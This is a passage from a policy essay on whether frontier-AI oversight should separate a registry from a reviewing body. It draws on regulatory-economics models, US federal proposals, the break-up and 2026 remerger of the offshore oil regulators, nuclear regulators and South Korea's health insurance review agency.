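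In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole apply a model of career concerns to officials with several tasks. In such models, outsiders judge an official's ability from results, and the official works harder when extra effort will improve that judgment. If an agency pursues several missions, outsiders can tell less from its results about how well anyone did any one of them, so extra effort earns less credit. They find that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that multiple missions weaken them, especially when the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is really pursuing.

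New York's DIGIT could run into this problem. If its first annual report described a complete register and criticised no developer, legislators could not tell whether the staff had examined the quarterly risk assessments and found them sound, or had spent the year on registration. A head who hopes for promotion would have little reason to move staff from registration to examination. A separate review body would make the difference visible. A rule requiring DIGIT to publish how many assessments it examined, how deeply, and what it found might do the same at lower cost.

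Dewatripont and colleagues also conclude that agencies with multiple missions receive less autonomy. This matters especially for a reviewer, which needs control over money, access and publication. A registrar can work well under close ministerial supervision, but if the reviewer is in the same agency, that supervision may extend to the reviewer's findings.

Another argument comes from a model by Dewatripont and Tirole, which Laffont (2000) describes in *Multiregulation and Development*, a review of research on dividing regulation. In the model, investigators are rewarded only through the decision that follows. An investigator who has found a good reason to approve a project has an incentive not to look for a reason against it, because finding one would lead to no decision and a smaller reward. Two investigators, each looking for one kind of evidence, will search more thoroughly. This is a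 reason not to make one office responsible for both promoting AI and finding its dangers, but it has less to do with registers.

### Splitting regulators to resist capture

The first two mechanisms assume honest officials with limited time. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) considers the risk of capture, where officials serve the company instead of the public.

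In the model, a company earns extra profit because it knows something about itself that the government does not. A regulator who discovers part of this information can report it, which ends the extra profit, or stay silent in return for a share of that profit. To keep regulators honest, the government has to make reporting at least as attractive as silence, which is expensive.

Laffont and Martimort split tasks and monitoring tools among several regulators, so that each learns something different and does not know what the others have learned. A regulator and the company then find it difficult to agree on a price for the regulator's silence, because its value depends on what another regulator knows and will report. Since secret deals are harder to strike, the government can spend less on preventing them. They conclude that separation can act as a commitment against capture and leave society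 better off. They derive this for the case in which regulators make offers that the company accepts whatever its private information.

The model only partly fits a registrar and a reviewer. A registrar who only stores Dunmore's safety case has discovered nothing and has little information that Dunmore would pay to keep quiet. But the registrar holds a copy that the reviewer cannot alter, so a captured reviewer could not hide Dunmore's one-tenth limit from a later investigator.

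*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) comes closer to that situation. In its model, a monitor may inspect a company's safety precautions before an accident, and the same monitor or a separate one may investigate afterwards. Both check whether the company took enough care. The paper assumes that the cost of hiding a bribe rises faster than the bribe's size. In an invented example where hiding a payment of x costs x², two payments of 5 cost 50 to hide and one payment of 10 costs 100. A single monitor who does both jobs can therefore reduce the cost of hiding a bribe by spreading it over more occasions. A separate investigator removes some of those occasions and may also expose the earlier deal.

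Hiriart and colleagues find that this separation makes capture cheaper to prevent and leads to more frequent investigations. They therefore question the US Department of Energy's decision to merge the office that gave its sites safety guidance and support with the office that conducted safety oversight. Their result is a reason to keep the person who reviewed Osprey 2 in March out of the August investigation, but it is not a direct reason to move the register.

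Laffont observes that the main weakness of these arguments is their assumption that the separated regulators will not collude. If they collude perfectly, the government in effect has a single regulator again. Frontier AI is a small field, so staff in two new bodies might well have worked together at a laboratory. Laffont also cautions against having regulators supervise each other, because they can easily agree to overlook each other's failures.

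Separation could even increase corruption. Shleifer and Vishny argued in 1993 that several officials with power over one company will each demand a bribe, making the total excessive. Laffont considers this misleading because it ignores the government's ability to change the officials' incentives in response. Hiriart and colleagues think the argument may hold where institutions are weak. Even where institutions are strong and officials are honest, Dunmore could face two offices that each ask for the same documents in a different format.

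### A worked comparison

These models identify costs and benefits but do not measure them for an AI regulator. The comparison below is an illustration with invented inputs and does not come from any of the papers.

Suppose developers submit n filings a year. A share p of them contain a false claim, and each false claim on which nobody acts causes harm h. A single body detects a share d₁ of the false claims but suppresses a share s of those findings, perhaps to stay on good terms with developers. If there are two bodies, the reviewer detects a share d₂, a share l of the findings gets lost in the handover, and the arrangement costs c more a year. Two bodies are better when

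n × p × h × [d₂(1 − l) − d₁(1 − s)] > c

If four of 40 filings a year contain a false claim, a single body that detects 60 per cent of false claims finds 2.4 a year on average. If it suppresses a quarter of those findings, it acts on 1.8. Two bodies with the same detection rate also find 2.4, and if they lose a tenth of the findings in the handover, they act on 2.16. Separation would therefore lead to action on 0.36 more false claims a year, or about one more every three years.

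If the separate reviewer is less capable and detects only 50 per cent, it finds 2.0 and loses 0.2. That leaves 1.8, the same as with one body, but at a higher cost.

The table shows how the yearly gain or loss changes with the two least certain inputs. The other inputs stay the same.

| Share of findings that the single body suppresses | Separate reviewer detects 60% | Separate reviewer detects 55% | Separate reviewer detects 50% |
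|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.72 | +0.54 | +0.36 |
| 25% | +0.36 | +0.18 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.18 | −0.36 |

When the two arrangements detect false claims equally well, separation leads to action on more of them only if a single body would suppress more findings than two bodies would lose. The bottom row therefore also applies to a single agency with a protected review division. If that division could cut suppression from 25 to 10 per cent, the advantage of a second organisation would disappear.

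Whether a gain of 0.36 is worth the money depends on how much harm a false claim does. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for employing a high-quality AI engineer. If separation meant hiring five more such people, c would be at least $5 million, and the average harm from a false claim would have to exceed about $14 million. But the average is a poor guide because most false claims might do no harm while one could contribute to a catastrophe, and nobody has good data on how often that would happen.

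The formula also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly rejects sound claims delays useful models, and an independent reviewer might do this more often. The formula treats detection and suppression as unrelated, but examiners who expect the head of their organization to suppress a finding may stop looking for one. Suppression would also be the hardest input for an outsider to estimate, because suppressed findings leave little trace.

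### A small field with few experts

The strongest argument for a single body is that there are not enough experts for two. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field of frontier safety evaluation has a few hundred full-time specialists. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect talent to be the scarcest resource and note that it is increasingly concentrated in private companies. In the worked comparison, separation loses its benefit if dividing the experts between two bodies lowers detection from 60 to 50 per cent.

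Laffont reached a similar conclusion about developing countries with few trained regulators. He tentatively advised them to begin with centralised regulation and simple rules while they trained more people, and to partly divide the work once regulation became more sophisticated. AI regulators in rich countries have more money, but they cannot use it to quickly increase the number of people who know how to draw dangerous behaviour out of a new model.

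A registry can be staffed mostly by administrators, so a separate reviewer that employs all the testers should detect about as much as a combined body would. The registrar could borrow a specialist when its staff can't tell whether a technical filing is complete. The shortage of testers is a better argument against splitting the testing itself, because California, New York, Illinois and the federal government could easily end up competing for the same people.

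Nguyen and colleagues favour a split that does require scarce skills. They would separate three functions structurally and financially from the outset: writing the specifications of what counts as safe and tested, building shared testing infrastructure, and evaluating the models. Neutral funders would pay for the specifications, industry would pay for the infrastructure, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. To ease the skills shortage, developers would lend engineers to build the shared tools, and a scholarship scheme would train career evaluators. The scheme would take years to train many people, but the shared tools could help sooner because evaluators would not each have to build their own.

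Because there are few developers, a second organisation would also have a high cost per filing. It would need a head, a budget office and secure computers whether it oversaw five companies or five hundred. If it had the same access to unreleased models as the first, spies would have a second target. Nguyen and colleagues expect that any body with such access at every leading laboratory would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A separate registrar can avoid most of this risk by holding documents and leaving model access and the most sensitive test results with the reviewer.

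The small number of developers also strengthens the case for separation. A registrar that deals with the same five companies every quarter will come to know their staff well, and if one company stopped cooperating, it would leave a large gap in the register. A combined body therefore has a stronger motive to suppress a finding here than it would if it oversaw thousands of small firms.

Having two bodies can also leave less time for review before a release. Under Google's proposal, developers would submit a model for review up to 30 days before release. If the registrar took five days to check the papers and pass them on, the reviewer would lose a sixth of that period. The formula may count a finding as lost if it arrives after the release. Dunmore could avoid the delay by sending the same filing to both bodies on the same day, as Illinois requires for incident reports.

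Separation may also provide less independence in the United States than it seems to. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, following the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Two federal agencies with separate heads and budgets would still answer to one person, as two divisions of a single agency would. Separating them could protect a reviewer from a registrar's worries about late filings, but not from a president who wanted a particular company to succeed.

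The disagreement over timing is harder to resolve. Laffont would start with one body and divide it later, whereas Nguyen and colleagues would separate the two from the beginning. A single body can start sooner with the people available, but its head may later resist giving up staff and powers. A legislature that starts with one body could at least give the review division its own budget and the right to publish, and set a date for deciding whether to separate it. This arrangement would be worth keeping if it limited suppression.

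### Federal proposals and the FINRA model

The US federal government had no settled system for overseeing frontier models in mid-2026. Thomas recounts that the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off its Fable 5 model after the release. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. People dissatisfied with this approach made several proposals, the most prominent of which borrowed from finance.

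The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for broker-dealers, the American firms that buy and sell securities. It is a self-regulatory organisation, so the industry funds it and helps run it. Broker-dealers must belong to it, and its rules have the force of law. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can change its rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

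Google adopted this structure in a policy framework in June 2026. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, which he wanted operating by the end of the year. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the body would test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI regulator under the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing that plan at the end of July.

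In a body like this, the same organisation would keep the list of members and receive and test their models. Thomas would separate the enforcement staff, who examine developers, from the technical staff, who design the tests. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the federal supervisor and finally to a court. The supervisor, rather than the industry body, would decide which companies had to join, because existing members might set the membership rules to suit themselves. This puts an important part of the registrar's job outside the organisation that does the testing. The supervisor could also keep a registry of approved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

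Independence from the industry is the obvious concern. Nguyen and colleagues compare evaluators funded by the companies they assess to the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. They doubt that a majority of public governors solves the problem, because those governors' interests can shift over time. Thomas expects rivalry between developers to help, because each wants someone to scrutinise its competitors. He would also raise the money through a levy on computing providers, so that no single developer could threaten the budget.

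He concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including high salaries, industry funding and faster rulemaking. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination and has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory bodies. This is a reasonable prediction about Congress, but it does not show that a self-regulatory body would review models better.

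### Building on CAISI

OpenAI also published a framework in June 2026, in which it identified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as having the core expertise on which to build federal oversight. CAISI evaluates frontier models before deployment, helps develop standards, coordinates with other agencies and foreign governments, and assesses the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate.

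Thomas accepts OpenAI's point about expertise but thinks CAISI may need to be split. A new supervisor, still in the Commerce Department but outside NIST, would take over CAISI's work on evaluating models and coordinating federal agencies, and would oversee a FINRA-like industry body. Standards, international work and the assessment of adversaries would stay where they are. This would separate a standards office from a regulator, but it would also divide one of the few teams of government specialists. The Commerce Department also traditionally promotes industry. Combining promotion with oversight contributed to the break-up of the US offshore oil agency after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill.

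### Government examiners or licensed verifiers

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have the government do the testing first. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file their safety frameworks with a federal regulator, which would publish them in a catalogue. They would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research.

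The blueprint divides review into compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework meets federal standards. The annual audit in Illinois mostly checks compliance. In Dunmore's case, an adequacy examiner would ask whether a one-tenth limit on further training was strict enough. ARI would let private verifiers help assess compliance but would never delegate judgements of adequacy, because they affect what the next set of standards will require.

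Private verifiers would be phased in. At first the government would conduct every examination. Once an official certified that enough accredited verifiers existed for a type of risk, each developer would be examined by both the government and a verifier the developer chose. In the last stage, two verifiers would examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still conduct a share of all examinations, partly to check the verifiers' work. ARI expects the government to lack the capacity for all the examinations before it lacks the competence to do them. That is optimistic about federal hiring, although the blueprint calls for dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

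The blueprint is neutral on whether there should be one body or two. Congress could place standards, assurance and disclosure in a single department or divide them among several. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Before then, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review each function.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would rely on private verifiers much sooner. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the largest would also have to hire a licensed independent verification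 organisation for continuing assessments.

The bill gives the government's records and the testing of developers to different organisations, but one official, an under secretary of commerce, would write the rules, handle the records, evaluate incident reports and license the verifiers. That official could compare a verifier's assessments with the incidents that followed, but might hesitate to admit that a federally licensed verifier had missed something.

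A White House accord is the weakest arrangement. President Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives no office the power to demand a filing or stop a release.

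The table compares the proposals that would place legal duties on developers.

| Proposal | Who registers | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FINRA-like body | The industry body, to which developers submit models | The same body | The industry | The body, once its review becomes a condition of US deployment |
| CAISI as supervisor, OpenAI's starting point as Thomas develops it | The federal supervisor decides who must join the industry body | The industry body, with evaluation expertise in the supervisor | Computing providers, through a levy | The industry body before deployment. The supervisor can suspend a model afterwards |
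| ARI's blueprint | A federal regulator | Government examiners, with accredited verifiers later | Developers pay for verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs | Senior federal officials for 72 hours, and longer if the government goes to court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department handles incident reports, and developers publish their frameworks | Licensed verifiers, for the very largest developers | Developers retain their own verifiers | Developers' frameworks must cover deployment decisions |

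### When two reviewers disagree

A developer under the second stage of ARI's plan would have two reviewers, who might disagree about a model. Laffont, drawing on work by Sah and Stiglitz, supposes that each reviewer approves a bad project with probability p₁ and rejects a good one with probability p₂. The government can require both approvals or only one.

With invented error rates of 20 per cent for both kinds of mistake, requiring both approvals lets through 4 per cent of unsafe models but blocks 36 per cent of safe ones. Accepting either approval reverses these figures. If ν is the share of projects that are good, W the value of approving a good one and V the cost of approving a bad one, requiring both is better when

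(1 − ν)(1 − p₁)p₁V > ν(1 − p₂)p₂W

With equal error rates, this reduces to (1 − ν)V > νW. If 95 per cent of models were safe, requiring both approvals would be worthwhile only if the harm from an unsafe release were more than 19 times the benefit of a safe one. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could easily meet that condition, but a chatbot with a new writing style probably would not. Laffont similarly says that questions of public health and security favour requiring both approvals.

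ARI leans towards caution, and the blueprint would halt further development or deployment until any dispute about a safeguard's adequacy is resolved. But the calculation assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently. If both run the same tests on Osprey 2, they will probably miss the same danger, and the second approval will add little protection.

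## Offshore oil and nuclear power: splitting collection and promotion from safety

The United States separated revenue collection, leasing and safety enforcement for offshore oil in 2010 and 2011, then partly reversed the separation in 2026. Before 2010 one agency, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), leased the seabed to oil companies, collected what they owed the government and enforced safety rules on their rigs. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and started the largest oil spill in US waters. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar partly blamed the agency's structure and broke the agency up. If he was right, this supports keeping an AI registry separate from its reviewers.

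### One agency with three jobs

Interior Secretary James Watt created MMS by departmental order in January 1982. By 2010 it had collected more than $210 billion and was bringing in $13 billion a year, about 99 per cent of the Interior Department's revenue (Snow, 2010, *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*). MMS distributed the money to states, counties, Native American tribes and the federal treasury. The agency had about 1,700 employees, and Salazar told senators that 62 inspectors covered the offshore industry.

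Companies pay royalties on the oil and gas they produce, so more drilling brings in more money, and a safety order that stops a rig delays that money. An AI registrar who charges Dunmore a fixed fee has no financial interest in whether Osprey 2 goes on sale. The registrar would be more like the Minerals Management Service (MMS) if its fees rose with the number of models released or with developers' sales. But MMS did not keep the royalties it collected, so any pressure to favour production had to come mainly from politicians who wanted the oil or the money.

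### What the inquiries found

The department's inspector general had already documented misconduct at MMS. A 2008 investigation found that about a third of the staff at an office near Denver, which accepted some royalties as oil and gas and then sold them, had taken gifts from energy companies. A May 2010 report found that inspectors in the Lake Charles, Louisiana, district office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sports events from companies. One inspector had carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

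These conflicts were between an official's duty and private interests, and they could arise even in an agency with only one mission. For example, an inspector at an agency responsible only for safety might hope to work for the company he inspects. There was less evidence of conflict between missions. Senator Robert Menendez accused MMS of suppressing recommendations from government ocean scientists and letting projects go ahead. Hagerty (2012), in *Department of the Interior (DOI) Reorganization of Ocean Energy Programs*, notes that past investigations had focused on how MMS managed revenue.

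The presidential commission on the spill traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors. It also found that competing missions and a chronic lack of resources had left MMS unable to keep up with the industry. Dividing the agency could fix the competing missions but not the lack of resources.

### How Salazar divided the agency

Salazar signed the order on 19 May 2010, 29 days after the explosion. In June he renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE) and appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to run it during the transition. The revenue staff left on 1 October 2010 to form the Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR). A year later BOEMRE split into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Salazar planned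 to give 700 employees each to ONRR and BOEM and 300 to BSEE.

Bromwich told Congress in the Department of the Interior's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies* (2011) that the department had first moved revenue collection out of the offshore regulator's chain of command. Separating leasing from safety, he said, would then give permit engineers and inspectors more independence, more control of their budget and a clearer mission.

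The reorganization separated revenue collection from leasing more fully than it separated safety from leasing. ONRR reported to the assistant secretary for policy, management and budget, while BOEM and BSEE both reported to the assistant secretary for land and minerals, so one political appointee still oversaw both lease sales and drilling safety. Senator Barbara Boxer had asked Salazar whether he would move safety out of MMS entirely, because she doubted that a division inside the agency would change its culture. The presidential commission wanted the head of the safety body to serve a fixed term, but the secretary could dismiss BSEE's director at any time. Britain had gone further after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988, moving offshore safety from its energy department to the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

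Each of the new bodies handled a different stage of a well. BOEM sold the lease, studied the environmental effects and approved the company's exploration plan. BSEE then reviewed the application to drill, inspected the rig and enforced the rules, and ONRR collected royalties once the well produced. BSEE needed BOEM's files for its work, and BOEM said sharing information was essential to keep leasing, plan approval and permitting from suffering. The two bureaus signed agreements on how to coordinate and kept offices in the same three regional cities. In 2012, Hagerty found none of the major disruptions that some companies and state officials had feared.

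### What the split changed

Much of the reform came before BSEE existed. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Completes Reorganization of the Former MMS* (2011) describes two rules that BOEMRE issued in autumn 2010, when it still ran both leasing and safety. The Drilling Safety Rule set standards for well design and required an engineer to certify that the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency, met new requirements. The Workplace Safety Rule required every operator to maintain a safety and environmental management programme.

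BOEMRE also barred inspectors from inspecting a former employer's facilities and required them to report attempts to influence their work. Between September 2010 and April 2011, inspectors in the Gulf withdrew from assignments more than 50 times under this policy. The rule responded directly to the Lake Charles case, but it was awkward to apply in small towns where offshore companies were the main employers.

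| Change | Who made it | Did it depend on the split? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue staff under a different assistant secretary | Salazar, October 2010 | Yes |
| A safety bureau with its own director and budget | Salazar, October 2011 | Yes |
| New drilling and workplace safety rules | BOEMRE, autumn 2010 | No |
| Recusal policy for inspectors | BOEMRE, 2010 | No |
| First formal training curriculum for inspectors | BOEMRE, by July 2011 | No |
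| Recruitment of engineers and inspectors | BOEMRE, from autumn 2010 | No, but it needed money from Congress |

Getting more money was harder than reorganising. In July 2011, Bromwich complained that a House spending bill left out a requested $55 million increase in the inspection fees companies paid. Fines were also too low to deter companies. The maximum was $40,000 a day per incident, while a drilling operation could cost more than $1 million a day. Bromwich believed only Congress could make the penalties meaningful.

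The Government Accountability Office (GAO) then reviewed the results several times. Its 2012 report, *Interior's Reorganization Complete, but Challenges Remain in Implementing New Requirements*, examined inspection records from 2000 to September 2011. For about half of the violations, the department's database lacked information on when inspectors had found the problem or whether the company had fixed it. The new safety bureau therefore inherited incomplete records of the industry it policed. A separate AI reviewer would face the same problem if its registrar had never checked whether developers corrected faulty filings.

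In 2016 GAO reported that BSEE had made limited progress on investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement, and still relied on procedures from before Deepwater Horizon. In 2017 GAO blamed weak leadership. BSEE had spent several years on a plan to send inspectors to the riskiest facilities, but headquarters had designed it with little help from regional staff, who then found faults in it. BSEE had no duty to sell leases or collect royalties, so such duties did not cause these problems. The problems do not prove that separation failed, since a combined agency might have done worse.

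Inspection counts do not settle the matter, because they do not measure how thorough the inspections were. The Interior Department recorded about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, when it oversaw nearly 1,300 offshore structures, or about nine inspections per structure. Comparison with 2010 is also difficult, because companies have since removed many old platforms in shallow water and moved more of their drilling into deep water.

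Accidents are no better as a measure. Deaths, fires and small spills rise and fall with the amount of drilling, and the government stopped most deepwater drilling for several months in 2010. Disasters are too rare to show whether reform worked. Before Deepwater Horizon, the last American offshore blowout of similar notoriety happened near Santa Barbara, California, in 1969. BSEE existed for slightly less than 15 years. If the chance of such a blowout is one in 40 each year, there is a 68 per cent chance of going 15 years without one, even if reform has no effect.

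### Carrigan's objection

In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the political scientist Christopher Carrigan compares performance ratings across federal agencies and finds that regulators that also do other kinds of work perform worse on average. But he doubts the usual view that combining missions explains what went wrong at MMS.

Carrigan's first reason is that MMS had put its revenue collectors and offshore regulators in separate divisions long before Salazar moved the revenue office. The two groups worked largely in different cities and had little to do with each other. Carrigan also argues that the agency's leniency reflected what elected politicians wanted. Presidents and members of Congress from both parties had pressed for more offshore production, and the long period without a major spill had given them little reason to demand stricter oversight.

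The history of royalties fits this account. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on some deepwater production to encourage companies to drill there. That choice makes more sense if the government wanted more oil than if it cared most about revenue. On 31 March 2010, less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama announced plans to open new areas to offshore drilling.

If Carrigan is right, moving officials into a new bureau does little when the politicians above them still want production. His argument is stronger against the idea that revenue collection weakened safety regulation than against the idea that leasing did. Leasing and safety staff at MMS shared a division and dealt with the same companies, so the promotion of drilling could have influenced safety decisions even if royalty collection played no part. The political pressure he describes would also tend to reach inspectors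 through a head who was responsible for leasing.

For AI, his argument implies that a reviewer's independence from ministers who want developers to succeed may matter more than its independence from the registrar. A legislature could separate the two bodies and still get a timid reviewer.

### Reunification in 2026

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum announced in April 2026 that he would merge BOEM and BSEE, and he signed the order on 10 July. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives all the functions, staff and powers of both bureaus to a new body with a single director. ONRR stays separate, under its own assistant secretary, to avoid future conflicts of interest over revenue, according to the order. The merger therefore ends the separation between promoting drilling and policing it. Revenue collection remains separate from safety enforcement,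 even though Carrigan found little evidence that combining those two roles had caused the damage.

According to the order, the two bureaus had duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff, and coordinating them took too much effort. Its other arguments are that the 2010 disaster resulted mainly from failures by companies, and that the safety reforms adopted since then remain in force as regulations. The point about reforms agrees with the evidence that rules produced much of the improvement in safety. The argument about company failures is weaker, because even if a company failed to control a well, a better regulator might have stopped the failure in time.

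A single agency could save some effort. In its *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the Department of the Interior promises one review process for plans and permits and an end to the agreements BOEM and BSEE had needed to work together. The industry welcomed the change. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, told Rigzone in *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two overlapping agencies administer the same statute could cause inconsistencies and delays.

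Opponents fear a return to the arrangement of 2010. In a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *new bureau will oversee both offshore drilling and seabed mining*, Donald Boesch, who served on the presidential commission, warned of the old conflict between promoting offshore oil and overseeing its safety. On 8 July four Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee (2026), they argue that the department had given little detail on how a merger would strengthen safety enforcement. They also note that about 95 per cent of offshore production now comes from deep water, where accidents are harder to prevent and control. Northey and Stevenson (2026) covered the request in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, and Burgum signed the order two days later.

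The merger coincides with large cuts. According to the department's figures, the combined workforce funded directly by its budget fell from 1,304 full-time posts in 2025 to 1,096 in 2026, and the 2027 request would reduce it to 874. Total funding would fall from $403 million to $296 million. Only marine minerals, which includes leasing seabed minerals, would receive more money. Environmental programmes and enforcement would lose a third of their funding.

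The merger makes these cuts harder to trace, although an administration could have made them while keeping two bureaus. In 2026 BSEE had a budget line of $157 million for operations, safety and regulation, and BOEM had one of $70 million for conventional energy. The proposed budget puts leasing, inspections, investigations and enforcement into one line of $186 million. A director could move money from inspections to lease sales within that line, and a member of Congress would have to read the detailed accounts to notice.

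How much of the separation survives depends on decisions the new agency has not yet made. Its director has until April 2027, nine months after the order, to settle the structure, including clear internal lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement. A report on the inspection programme is due by July 2027. When the plan first appeared, Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, found few details on how the agency would keep enforcement independent of leasing. He also noted that the department had moved in the opposite direction only three years earlier, transferring safety oversight of offshore wind farms from BOEM to BSEE.

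In August the agency proposed loosening the safety rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including requirements for relief rigs and blowout containment, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. The Department of the Interior had promised "No Regulatory Rollbacks" in *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, though that promise was about the transition itself. President Trump had ordered more development in Alaska well before the merger, so a separate BSEE might have proposed the same changes. In November the agency completed its first lease sale for seabed minerals, as The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre* (2026) reported. The agency still had an acting director when it announced the sale in October.

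### Order or statute

Interior secretaries Watt in 1982, Salazar in 2010 and Burgum in 2026 each reorganised offshore regulation by signing an order. Hagerty notes that no statute had created the agencies, so Salazar could replace them without changing one. This allowed him to act within a month of the explosion, while public attention was at its height, but it also left his successors free to reverse the decision.

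Salazar knew about this weakness and told senators in May 2010 that Congress should raise the agency's standing and make its director subject to confirmation. Members introduced bills in 2011 to write the new structure into law. A House committee approved one and a Senate committee held hearings on another, but by July 2012 Congress had scheduled no further action. BSEE therefore went on without a statute of its own, and in 2026 its supporters in Congress could ask for an investigation but could not rely on a law requiring the separation.

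Congress can still use the budget to slow a merger or attach conditions to it, though supporters of those limits have to win the argument again every year. BOEM and BSEE had separate appropriations for 2026, and the department needs Congress to approve the unified account it has requested for 2027. The House in July and the Senate in August passed different stopgap bills that would mostly continue 2026 funding levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026).

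A government that wants to create an AI review body quickly could start with an order, as Salazar did. It would then need to pass a statute before the next change of government, or before interest in the accident that prompted the reform faded.

### Nuclear regulators in the United States and Japan

Congress split the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) by statute. A 1954 law had required the AEC both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. In 1961 the commission tried to separate the two roles internally by giving its regulatory staff their own director, but critics continued to doubt its independence. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

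The NRC inherited staff and habits from the AEC. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced some of the NRC's work. Separation had changed the NRC's legal duties in a day, but its staff's assumptions took much longer to change, as Bromwich also expected at MMS.

The NRC has lasted more than 50 years, over three times as long as BSEE, but the statute that created it has protected its independence less well than its existence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors and to consider the benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The next month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its five commissioners, before Hanson's term ended.

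Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, used to be part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, an independent parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. In September 2012 a new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened under the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with parliament's consent. The law also restricts the return of staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, so that officials do not have to please a future employer. The American reforms included no equivalent rule for staff moving between BSEE and BOEM.

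The authority gained more specialists of its own in 2014 by absorbing a technical support organisation. It has also been willing to reach unwelcome findings. In November 2024, for example, it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. But it has lost some power to the industry ministry. A 2023 law moved the limit on how long reactors may operate from the authority's own legislation to a law that the ministry administers. Four of the five commissioners had accepted the change. The fifth, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against it because he saw no new scientific or technical evidence for it.

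## South Korea's health insurance: one payer and a separate reviewer

South Korea's single public health insurer, the National Health Insurance Service (NHIS), enrols members, collects premiums and pays hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. A separate public agency, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service (HIRA), decides how much of each bill is justified and assesses the quality of care. The separation dates from 2000 and rests on a statute, unlike the one between the American offshore bureaus. The National Health Insurance Act, in the version listed under the Ministry of Health and Welfare (2024), has a chapter for each agency, so a minister could not merge them by signing an order.

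In health insurance, providers are those who treat patients or dispense medicines, and claims are their requests for payment. Providers wanted their claims reviewed by a body that did not share the insurer's interest in cutting them.

### Why South Korea created two agencies

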